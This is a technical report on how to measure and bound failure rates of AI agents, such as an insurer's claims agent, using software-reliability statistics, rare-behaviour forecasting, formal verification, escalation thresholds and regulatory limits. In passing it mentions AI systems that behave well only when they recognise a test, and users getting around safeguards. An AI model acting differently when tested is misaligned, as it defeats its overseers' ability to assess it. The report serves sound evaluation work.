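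Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a nuclear reactor whose operator offered to test its emergency shutdown software on 5,000 simulated demands. A regulator won't accept software with a known fault, so after any failure the developer has to fix the fault and start another test. Requiring 4,603 new successes can be less strict than it seems, because it ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes, and the failure may be a sign of poor work or an overly complex design. A developer who can repeat the same test without limit will also eventually pass it, even without improving the software.

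Their alternative is Bayesian and starts from a flat prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely. If the software has failed once, the test requires 6,635 cases in total, whenever that failure came. Software that fails on the first case then has to pass another 6,634, while software that fails on the 4,602nd has to pass only 2,033 more. Each further failure adds between about 1,400 and 1,800 cases.

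This rule assumes that a fix never introduces a new fault. That is a risky assumption for an agent based on a language model, because a new sentence in its instructions can affect every decision it makes. The insurer would be safer starting again with new claims and a longer test.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a period without failures implies about the next one. If software has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer starts from a flat prior, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

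t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If the two periods are equal (t = t₀), the probability is one half. After 2,995 claims without a wrongful refusal, the insurer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but it has only an even chance of getting through the next 2,995 claims without a wrongful refusal. Similarly, an observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion failure-free hours.

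An observer with a more favourable prior needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that the software has an even chance of surviving a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the testing added only four percentage points.

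### Why more testing and debugging don't get there

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did the same kind of calculation at NASA for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a tester would wait 1.14 million years for one copy of the system to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. Even then, the estimate would be very rough because it would rest on a single failure.

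Testing can go faster if the system normally receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system gets one input a day and a computer can test each in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to about 16 months. A claims agent can also work through old claims much faster than customers send in new ones. But the tester must check whether each answer was right, which for claims takes longer than running the agent.

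Developers can also use a reliability growth model, which predicts a program's reliability from how quickly it improves as they remove bugs. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend had continued, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight-control target. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. For five other programs, the testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

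The returns diminish because testers tend to first find the faults that cause frequent failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these barely improves reliability, and the repair may introduce a worse fault.

### Three programs instead of one

Engineers protect aircraft against hardware faults by installing several computers that vote, and developers can do the same with programs written by separate teams. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in a million, and the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If they fail independently, the system fails on about three inputs in 10^12. At one input per second, that is about 10^-8 failures per hour, a rate far too low to measure directly.

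Butler and Finelli calculate that if the programs do not fail independently, the failure probability could be anywhere between zero and about 1% per hour. Testing for independence requires looking for joint failures, which have to be as rare as the system failures that were too rare to measure. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures happen once in 100,000 hours. A one-year test would probably contain no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would claim a failure rate of 3 × 10^-8 per hour, which is over 300 times too low.

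Where programs fail often enough to study, the evidence is against their failures being independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed on 0.07% of them on average. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this can happen even if the teams writing the programs share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others for every team. Inputs also vary in difficulty in this way for AI models from different companies. Redundancy still improves reliability, but nobody can calculate by how much from the failure rates of the separate programs alone.

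### The same authors 20 years later

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made it possible to run far more tests in simulation. With so many tests, the main worry is whether the simulator is realistic and the program that checks the answers is correct, rather than chance. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor could fail on at most one demand in 10^9, compared with one in 10^7 for an earlier reactor.

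They also corrected a common misreading by other researchers, who had cited them as setting a fixed limit on the failure rate anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. If they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident people can be in a claim, taking into account any doubts about its assumptions.

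### Can evidence from before the test help?

An insurer usually knows something about its agent before testing it, such as how earlier versions performed. But a good track record gives only moderate confidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, Littlewood and Strigini, starting from a flat prior, put the probability that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes.

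Using such evidence in a Bayesian calculation normally requires a complete prior, which nobody can justify in detail. With conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as "I am 75% sure that the agent fails at most once in 100,000 cases". The result is the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with these beliefs gives after the test.

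Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is below a higher limit b. In the worst case, a good agent has a failure rate of exactly ε and a bad one is only just above b, which makes them as hard as possible to tell apart. After n independent tests without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below b is then

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

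With θ = 75%, ε = 1 in 100,000 and b = 1 in 10,000, confidence reaches 95% after about 20,500 tests. The ordinary calculation requires 29,956, so prior evidence reduces the number of tests by about a third. Prior evidence doesn't help with extreme targets. If ε is 10^-10 and b is 10^-9, confidence stays at its initial 75% after a million tests without a failure.

### When more successes make things worse

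All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for an assessor who doubts this. In its model, one failure can make another more likely. At the extreme, the outcomes are perfectly correlated, so the software either passes every test or fails every test.

A companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), points out that software that fails once in 10,000 cases would have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of perfectly correlated tests. The insurer could face a similar problem if its test contained only easy claims, or if the adjuster always overlooked a certain kind of error.

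The table applies their worst-case method to the example above, with a limit of 1 in 10,000. In the third column, the assessor sees a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. In the fourth, the assessor has the same doubt but is also 75% sure that the software has no faults.

| Tests without a failure | Confidence if tests are independent | With 5% doubt | With 5% doubt, if software may be perfect |
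|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 94% |

With 5% doubt, confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls, even though the software has passed every test. An agent that fails once in 100,000 cases should fail about ten times in a million tests. If it hasn't failed at all, the more likely explanation is that the tests are faulty. Perfect software would pass all million tests, so confidence doesn't fall in the last column, but it can't rise above 94% because faulty tests could produce the same result.

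Salako and Zhao think that a simple reactor protection system might be free of faults, but that self-driving cars can't be, because they rely on imperfect machine learning. The same goes for a claims agent that runs on a language model. For such systems, a few failures can help because they show that the tests can detect failures, which rules out perfect correlation. After enough further successes, confidence can approach 100%. But no amount of testing helps if the assessor's initial doubts are too strong.

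This is a worst-case analysis, and confidence would fall more slowly under a less pessimistic prior. The insurer can also investigate its doubts directly, for instance by including decisions it knows to be wrong among those the adjuster marks.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester can estimate how likely a question is to produce a particular bad answer instead of only checking whether one answer was acceptable. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability for each question in a small sample. They then use the highest probabilities in the sample to predict the highest probability among the questions in a much larger deployment.

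They found that these extreme probabilities follow a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the probability that only one question in n exceeds, then for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ C / n^d,

where C and d are constants that the tester estimates from the ten most dangerous questions in the sample. Suppose one claim in 100 has at least a 0.001% chance of a wrongful refusal and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Then −ln Q falls from 11.5 to 6.9, to 60% of its earlier value. If it falls to 60% again with each further factor of ten, one claim in 10,000 has at least a 1.6% chance of a wrongful refusal, and one in 100,000 at least an 8% chance. The insurer would get this warning from 1,000 claims, none of which had more than a small chance of going wrong.

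Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that accurate. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the requests.

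Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but they are too imprecise to certify a limit, and they come without a confidence level. The method also assumes that the questions after launch come from the same distribution as the sample, so it doesn't cover users who adapt their requests to get around the model's refusals. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, because they could not check longer forecasts.

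In most of their experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence instead of the total probability of all harmful answers. This takes little computation because a model can calculate the probability of a given sentence directly, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, they repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the harmful ones. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst question would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

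### Estimating the probability for a single question

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, dealt with that shortcut. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change with importance sampling:

estimate = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of answers sampled from the unsafe version, and h is 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Each answer has probability p in the original model and q in the unsafe version. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely in the unsafe version as in the original therefore counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer.

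With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues also showed that a single answer to each question can be misleading. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions and always took the model's most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

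Rewording a question, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in 10^12 to 1.5 in 1,000. An insurer that measured the risk for one wording of a claim would therefore know little about the risk for another customer's wording of the same claim. Estimates over many rewordings were more useful. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded questions to closely predict the worst risk among the other 70%.

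These experiments used fairly small models that answered single questions without step-by-step reasoning. The method also needs access to the model's internals and uses another model to classify answers as harmful.

It can also fail if the unsafe version rarely produces some of the harmful answers that the original model gives. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes very unstable or collapses in this case, even if the unsafe version produces many other harmful answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a second model by sampling only from the original and repeatedly shifting effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

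*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, produce a rare failure, excessively long answers, using only their prompts and answers. In its tests on open-weight models, the estimate depended strongly on the distribution of prompts the researchers chose as a reference. An insurer would have to use its own claims as the reference and define a wrongful refusal precisely enough for software to recognise it.

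### Deriving safety from a model of the world

Instead of extrapolating from tests, a developer can try to prove that an agent is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give this name to a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
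- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

For the claims agent, the specification could forbid automatic payments above $5,000, and the world model could describe how commands to the payment software move money. The verifier would then prove that no sequence of commands available to the agent leads to a larger payment. The proof would cover every claim, including those that nobody thought to test.

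Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give strong enough assurance for powerful AI systems. Testers may overlook a serious flaw, the world may change after launch, and a system that recognises tests could behave well only during them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. A better theory of structures later helped cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

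They also give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing a human to intervene, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the formula at the start of this section, the confidence in that claim is only 63%. Reaching 95% would take about three million miles without an intervention.

Developers can already prove limited properties of this kind. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves that an agent's actions stay within set limits, whatever the agent is trying to do. The proof requires every action with an outside effect to go through a small verified interface. It applies to a formal model of the software, not the running Python code, so it doesn't cover runtime bugs or hardware faults. It also can't establish whether what the agent writes is true. In the insurer's case, this method could enforce the $5,000 limit, but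 it couldn't show that a refusal was right.

### A bound on harm when the right theory is unknown

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, starts with a set of theories, each of which predicts what will happen and how likely an action is to cause harm. The developer doesn't need to know the correct world model. Each theory i starts with a prior weight P(i), and the system updates the weights as it observes data. A guard then blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

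The guard doesn't know which theory is true, but it can rely on the true one keeping some weight. If i* is the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ its weight never falls below

δ · P(i*),

however much data the system collects. The data need not be independent or exchangeable. The proof follows the inverse of the true theory's weight, which can't increase on average if that theory is generating the data. By a standard inequality, the probability that this inverse ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.

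Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and δ is 5%. With 95% probability, its weight always stays above 0.05%, so a guard that uses the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory above that cut-off will not underestimate the true probability. The guard would block a refusal if a theory with a weight of only 0.1% predicted a 20% chance that the family would lose its home, even if all the more likely theories predicted no harm.

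A larger set of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it leaves less prior weight for each. With a million equally likely theories, the cut-off falls to 5 in 100 million, so the guard has to account for many theories that the data have almost ruled out, and it may block nearly everything. The guarantee also doesn't cover the case where the true theory isn't in the set.

### What if the model is wrong?

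Critics object that such a bound is only as good as the world model behind it. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about software proofs in 1993, because a proof covers a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They suggest a cautious way to account for this, which is to assume that the system fails whenever the model is wrong:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong).

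If a developer proves a failure rate of one in a billion but there is a 1% chance that the model used in the proof omits something important, the bound on the overall probability of failure is just over 1%. A better proof can't lower that bound below 1%, so the developer needs better evidence for the model. If that evidence comes from comparing the model's predictions with what happens, the rule of three applies again, and showing that the model is wrong in fewer than one case in a million takes about three million correct predictions.

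Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that a world model's accurate predictions don't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research goals but says they "remain challenging to construct".

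A separate objection is that no fixed formal verifier can certify every acceptable case once cases become complex enough, as *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves. This is less damaging, because it doesn't invalidate the certificates a verifier does issue. The insurer could send uncertified claims to an adjuster, though the agent would then save less work.

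Dalrymple and colleagues answer the main objection by arguing that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more effects than can really occur. If the insurer doesn't know how long a payment takes to appear in its records, the model can allow for any delay up to a week. A proof that the agent never pays twice would then hold for every delay within that range. Developers can also use several models, or a probability distribution over models, as Bengio and colleagues do.

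*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their world models and keep checking them against what happens, so that they can detect and correct deviations. It cites early work in which researchers could measure the error of a learned model. Such checking would help with mistakes that become visible before they do much harm, such as a payment that takes eight days to appear, but not with a mistake whose first visible sign is a disaster.

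A proof is most convincing when the model it relies on is small. An engineer can list the commands that payment software accepts and block all others. No one has a comparable list of the ways refusing a claim can harm a family, so a proof about that harm would have to rely on a much less certain model.

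## What threshold follows from the costs of error?

The costs of right and wrong decisions determine how sure an agent should be before it acts. Suppose a right decision gains G, a wrong one loses L, and doing nothing has no effect. If the agent is right with probability p, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than zero when

p > L / (L + G).

If a mistake costs as much as a right decision gains, the threshold is 50%. If it costs 99 times as much, the threshold is 99%. One agent can therefore need very different thresholds for different decisions. If a right decision is worth $20, the threshold is 50% when a mistake costs $20 and 99.96% when it costs $50,000.

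The rule comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings to design the best possible reader. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule, which is to reject a character whenever the probability of its most likely reading is below a threshold. The rule doesn't require an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

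*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to how tests should score language models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never loses by guessing. A tester who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds t should deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With G = 1 and L = t/(1 − t), the formula above gives a threshold of exactly t. The penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for 90%. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gives a penalty of 2 points for the 75% threshold, but that would make answering worthwhile from 67% confidence.

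### When a person can decide instead

Doing nothing is rarely an option with an insurance claim, because somebody has to decide it eventually. Suppose the agent can hand the claim to an adjuster who errs with probability h and costs c. Handing it over is then worth (1 − h)G − hL − c, and the agent should act when

p ≥ 1 − h − c / (G + L).

The stake, G + L, is the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision. If the adjuster errs 2% of the time and costs one thousandth of the stake, the threshold is 97.9%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the threshold for a person who is always right (h = 0). *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives it for a fallible reviewer, in the case of a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one.

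If an adjuster's 20 minutes cost $20, the thresholds for different stakes are:

| Stake | Threshold if the adjuster errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|
| $20 | None, the agent should always act |
| $200 | 88% |
| $2,000 | 97% |
| $50,000 | 97.96% |

As the stakes grow, the cost of the adjuster's time matters less, and the threshold approaches the adjuster's accuracy of 98% rather than 100%. If the insurer demanded 99.9% for its largest claims, an agent that was 99% sure about one would have to pass it to an adjuster who is right 98% of the time, which would double the chance of error and cost more.

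The insurer therefore doesn't need a precise price for the harm. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculated the cost of review from reviewers' time and wages, and the cost of a mistake from the business lost when customers leave. An insurer that used this method might price a wrongful refusal at $3,000 when the family loses $50,000. Using the family's loss instead would raise the threshold only from 97.3% to 98.0%. If the adjuster erred 5% of the time instead of 2%, the threshold would fall by three points, so the insurer has more to gain from measuring its adjusters' error rate.

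That error rate has to be measured on the claims the agent would hand over, with adjusters working as they normally do, including any who simply accept the agent's proposals.

Both formulas compare the agent with an alternative, and *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) interprets the threshold as the value of that fallback. If a wrong decision is worth 0 and a right one is worth 1, doing nothing is worth L/(L + G) and a review is worth 1 − h − c/(G + L). When both are available, p has to exceed the larger of the two values. For example, suppose a mistake loses 99 times what a right decision gains, and a review is worth 0.979. If the agent is 98.5% sure, letting it act is better than a review, but doing nothing is better still, at 0.99.

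The agent may also be able to find out more before it decides. Suppose it is 95% sure about a claim with a stake of $2,000. Acting would cost an expected $100 in errors, and handing the claim over would cost $60 ($20 for the adjuster's time and $40 in expected errors). For $5, the agent can call a repair shop. The call has an 80% chance of raising the agent's probability of being right to 99.5% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 77%. The average is still 95%, but the agent can now act in the first case and hand over in the second, which brings the expected total to $25, including the call. Shaikh calls this the option value of continuing and shows how to calculate the best threshold at each step, but his experiment with two programming models used a fixed threshold, so it didn't test that calculation.

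### Unequal losses and unreliable probabilities

The formulas assume that every error costs the same. In the earlier example, 39 of the agent's 40 daily errors cost $20 each and one costs $50,000, an average of about $1,270. A single threshold based on that average would needlessly send many small claims to adjusters. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, recommends separate thresholds when some mistakes cost more or when confidence is less accurate for some cases. Setting separate thresholds takes more data. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes rise.

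The probability used in the formulas must also be valid for the claim in question, not an average over all claims. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold. If the threshold is 97.9% and the agent overstates its chances by five percentage points, it will act when the true probability is as low as 92.9%.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, point out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly known. They suggest a separate threshold for each possible answer, to compensate for overconfidence in some answers and underconfidence in others. On remote-sensing images of farmland, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at the same rejection rate. But they chose the thresholds using the same images on which they measured accuracy,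 which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust.

### Can the agent apply the threshold itself?

The insurer could tell the agent what mistakes cost and let it decide when to hand over a claim. If the insurer doesn't specify those costs, the threshold for handing over depends heavily on the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and gave them the accuracy of a simple prediction rule in similar cases. They estimated that GPT-5-mini would hand over half of its decisions when the rule was 53% accurate, and Llama 4 Maverick when it was 92% accurate. For two other models the estimate was above 100%, which means they tended to hand over decisions even when the rule was almost always right. In a different test, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's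 Gemma 3 27B declined to answer only when its confidence was below about 39%.

Telling models the costs of error helps some of them, but not enough. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

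Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tried penalties of up to 100 points and found that models almost never abstained. The researchers then applied the formula themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 points or more, this improved the scores of all ten models, but every score was still negative because the models were so overconfident that the formula let too many wrong answers through.

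A model can also abstain often without adjusting how often it abstains to the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The rate did respond when Moon applied an external threshold to the models' recalibrated confidence, but this method worked less well when it was calibrated on one set of trivia questions and used on another.

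Training can teach a model the arithmetic. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected costs before deciding, and it then made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of task it hadn't seen in training. When they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Most of these experiments used small or older models, and newer ones may do better. But an insurer has little reason to leave this step to the agent, since the hard part is getting a valid probability, and ordinary software can then compare two numbers without error.

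### How many serious errors are tolerable?

A good average result can hide a small chance of disaster. A company that earns $1 million in a normal year and has a 1% chance of bankruptcy each year can look profitable on average, but it has a 63% chance of going bankrupt within a century. Benefits to 99 patients don't compensate the hundredth for a fatal dose. A deployer may want to limit how often such outcomes happen, however much the agent saves.

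Such a limit depends on the number of decisions. The insurer's agent makes 365,000 a year. If the insurer tolerates one serious error in ten years, the serious-error rate must be below

1 / (10 × 365,000) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in 3.65 million. An agent that is wrong on 4% of claims makes 146,000 errors in ten years, and only one of those could be serious. Even at exactly this rate, there is a 63% chance of at least one serious error in any given decade. For a 95% chance of none, the rate would have to be about one in 71 million.

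This is far stricter than a threshold of 97.9% because the two limits have different purposes. The cost-based threshold is for choosing who should decide a particular claim. It depends on the costs and the alternatives, so it is the same for ten claims a year as for a million. The volume-based limit is meant to keep serious harm from the whole operation within what the insurer, its customers or a regulator will accept. It is based only on the number of serious errors and doesn't include the benefits of automation.

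If each automated decision saves $20, the agent saves $7.3 million a year. At $50,000 per serious error, those savings would cover 146 serious errors a year, but the limit allows one in ten years. By expected value, the limit makes sense only if a serious error costs at least $73 million. Someone who supports the limit may also believe that no savings can justify such harm.

An agent can pass one test and fail the other. If it makes 100 serious errors in a decade on claims where adjusters would have made 200, it is the better choice for each claim but still far over the limit. The insurer would then have to add safeguards or admit that its human process never met the limit either. An agent that makes ten decisions a year with a 1% serious-error rate averages one serious error in ten years, which is within the limit. But if a reviewer would make only a tenth as many serious errors, at little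 cost, the reviewer should decide.

### Best estimate or lower bound?

Suppose the accuracy threshold is 95% and the insurer has only its original test, in which the agent got 96 of 100 claims right. The observed accuracy of 96% meets the threshold, but the lower bound at 95% confidence is 91.1%, which falls short of it.

For a single decision, the insurer should use its best estimate of p. The expected value of acting is p(G + L) − L, which rises linearly with p, so if p is equally likely to be 92% or 98%, acting is worth as much as if p were certain to be 95%. L already includes the cost of being wrong, so using a lower bound as well would add a second safety margin and send claims to the adjuster when the agent should decide them. But the estimate should reflect everything the insurer knows. If the developer chose this version because it scored best out of ten, its true accuracy is probably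 below 96%.

A lower bound makes more sense for the decision to launch. If the agent's true accuracy is 91% instead of 96%, it will make 50 more errors every day until somebody notices. An insurer that can't accept this risk should require the lower bound to meet the threshold, and a regulator may require it too. The insurer can also mark more claims or start with 50 claims a day to learn more before it commits.

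Showing that an agent meets a limit on serious errors also requires an upper bound on its error rate instead of a best estimate. But for a limit of one in 3.65 million claims, a test would need about 11 million claims without a serious error, which is 30 years of work for the agent.

### Making mistakes cheaper

The insurer can also reduce the harm each mistake causes, so the agent doesn't have to be as reliable. If a right decision gains $20 and a mistake costs $50,000, acting is better than doing nothing only if the agent errs less than about once in 2,500 decisions. If the payment software limits the loss to $5,000, that limit rises to about once in 250.

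Reversing mistakes can help as much. Suppose 90% of wrongly refused customers appeal and get their money in time, at a cost of $100 each, while the other 10% lose $50,000. The average loss is then $5,090, which again allows about one error in 250. If only half do, the limit is about one in 1,250. The insurer should count how many refusals its staff reverse.

If a check catches 99% of the agent's serious errors before they reach customers, the agent can make one serious error in 36,500 decisions instead of one in 3.65 million. A second check that also catches 99% would allow one in 365 if the two checks miss errors independently, but only one in 3,650 if they miss so many of the same errors that one in 1,000 gets past both.

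These measures hardly change who should decide a large claim. Reducing the stake from $50,000 to $5,000 lowers the threshold for acting without an adjuster only from 97.96% to 97.6%, because the threshold still depends mostly on the adjuster's accuracy.

### Three uses compared

The table applies both methods to three uses, with invented costs and volumes. A good code draft saves a programmer $50, and a bad one wastes $25 of a reviewer's time. A correct medication change is worth $500, and a wrong one costs $99,500.

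| | Drafting code for review | Paying claims | Changing medication |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the agent doesn't act | A programmer writes the code | An adjuster decides | A doctor decides |
| Stake | $75 | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the person's decision | Already included | $20 | $50 |
| Person's error rate | Already included | 2% | 0.2% |
| **Threshold for one decision** | **33%** | **97%** | **99.75%** |
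| Decisions per year | 10,000 | 365,000 | 20,000 |
| Serious errors tolerated | One a year | One in ten years | One in ten years |
| Limit on serious errors after safeguards | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3.65 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Serious errors caught by safeguards | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| **Limit on the agent's own serious errors** | **1 in 500** | **1 in 36,500** | **1 in 20,000** |

The programming agent can be worth using even if most of its drafts are wrong, but only if reviewers read the drafts and discard the bad ones. If programmers approve drafts without reading them, the safeguards catch far fewer than 95% of serious errors, and a bad draft can cost much more than $25.

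The medication agent has the highest threshold for a single decision, but its limit on serious errors is looser than the claims agent's because it makes far fewer decisions. Its threshold also depends on the doctor's accuracy. Leaving the medication unchanged is worth 99.5% on the scale where a right change counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the doctor erred on 1% of changes instead of 0.2%, asking the doctor would be worth only 98.95%. For an agent that was 99.2% sure of a change, making it would then be better than asking the doctor, but leaving the medication unchanged would be better than either.

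## What failure rates do regulated fields and AI rules require?

An insurer that tolerates one serious error in ten years has chosen that limit itself. In some other fields, a regulator or a standard provides a figure. These figures range from missing 15% of patients with an eye disease to one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The insurer can't use one of these figures directly, because some are failures per hour, some are failures per use or per patient, and some are only comparisons with how often people fail.

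| Field | Limit | Who sets it | How a company shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner systems | About 10^-9 per flight hour for each kind of catastrophic failure | Aviation authorities | Engineering analysis, plus a controlled process for software |
| Industrial safety functions | 10^-1 to 10^-5 per use, or 10^-5 to 10^-9 per hour | An international standard | Failure calculations for hardware, recommended methods for software |
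| AI screening for diabetic eye disease | 85% of sick and 82.5% of healthy patients classified correctly | The developer, with the medical regulator | A clinical trial |
| AI support in breast screening | At most 20% more cancers between screenings than with two radiologists | The trial's protocol | A randomised trial |
| Driverless cars on California freeways | No failure rate in the 2026 ban | The state's motor vehicle department | Evidence that the company has corrected specific faults |
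| High-risk AI under the EU AI Act | No number | The developer chooses and declares a level | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment |
| NIST's AI risk framework | No number | Each organisation | Voluntary |

### One failure in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) translates this into an average probability of about 10^-9 or less per flight hour. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Less severe failures have looser limits of 10^-7 for hazardous ones, 10^-5 for major ones and 10^-3 for minor ones.

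The billion comes from a rough calculation that British regulators made for Concorde and later extended to other aircraft. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. All such faults together should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share of that limit, which is one per billion flight hours. The insurer could divide its limit in the same way. If it tolerates one serious error in ten years and can think of 20 kinds, each kind may happen once in 200 years.

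Engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often a dangerous combination of failures would occur, rather than testing an aircraft for a billion hours. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation assumes the parts fail independently, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for causes that could disable both at once, such as a fire, a maintenance mistake or an error in a shared specification.

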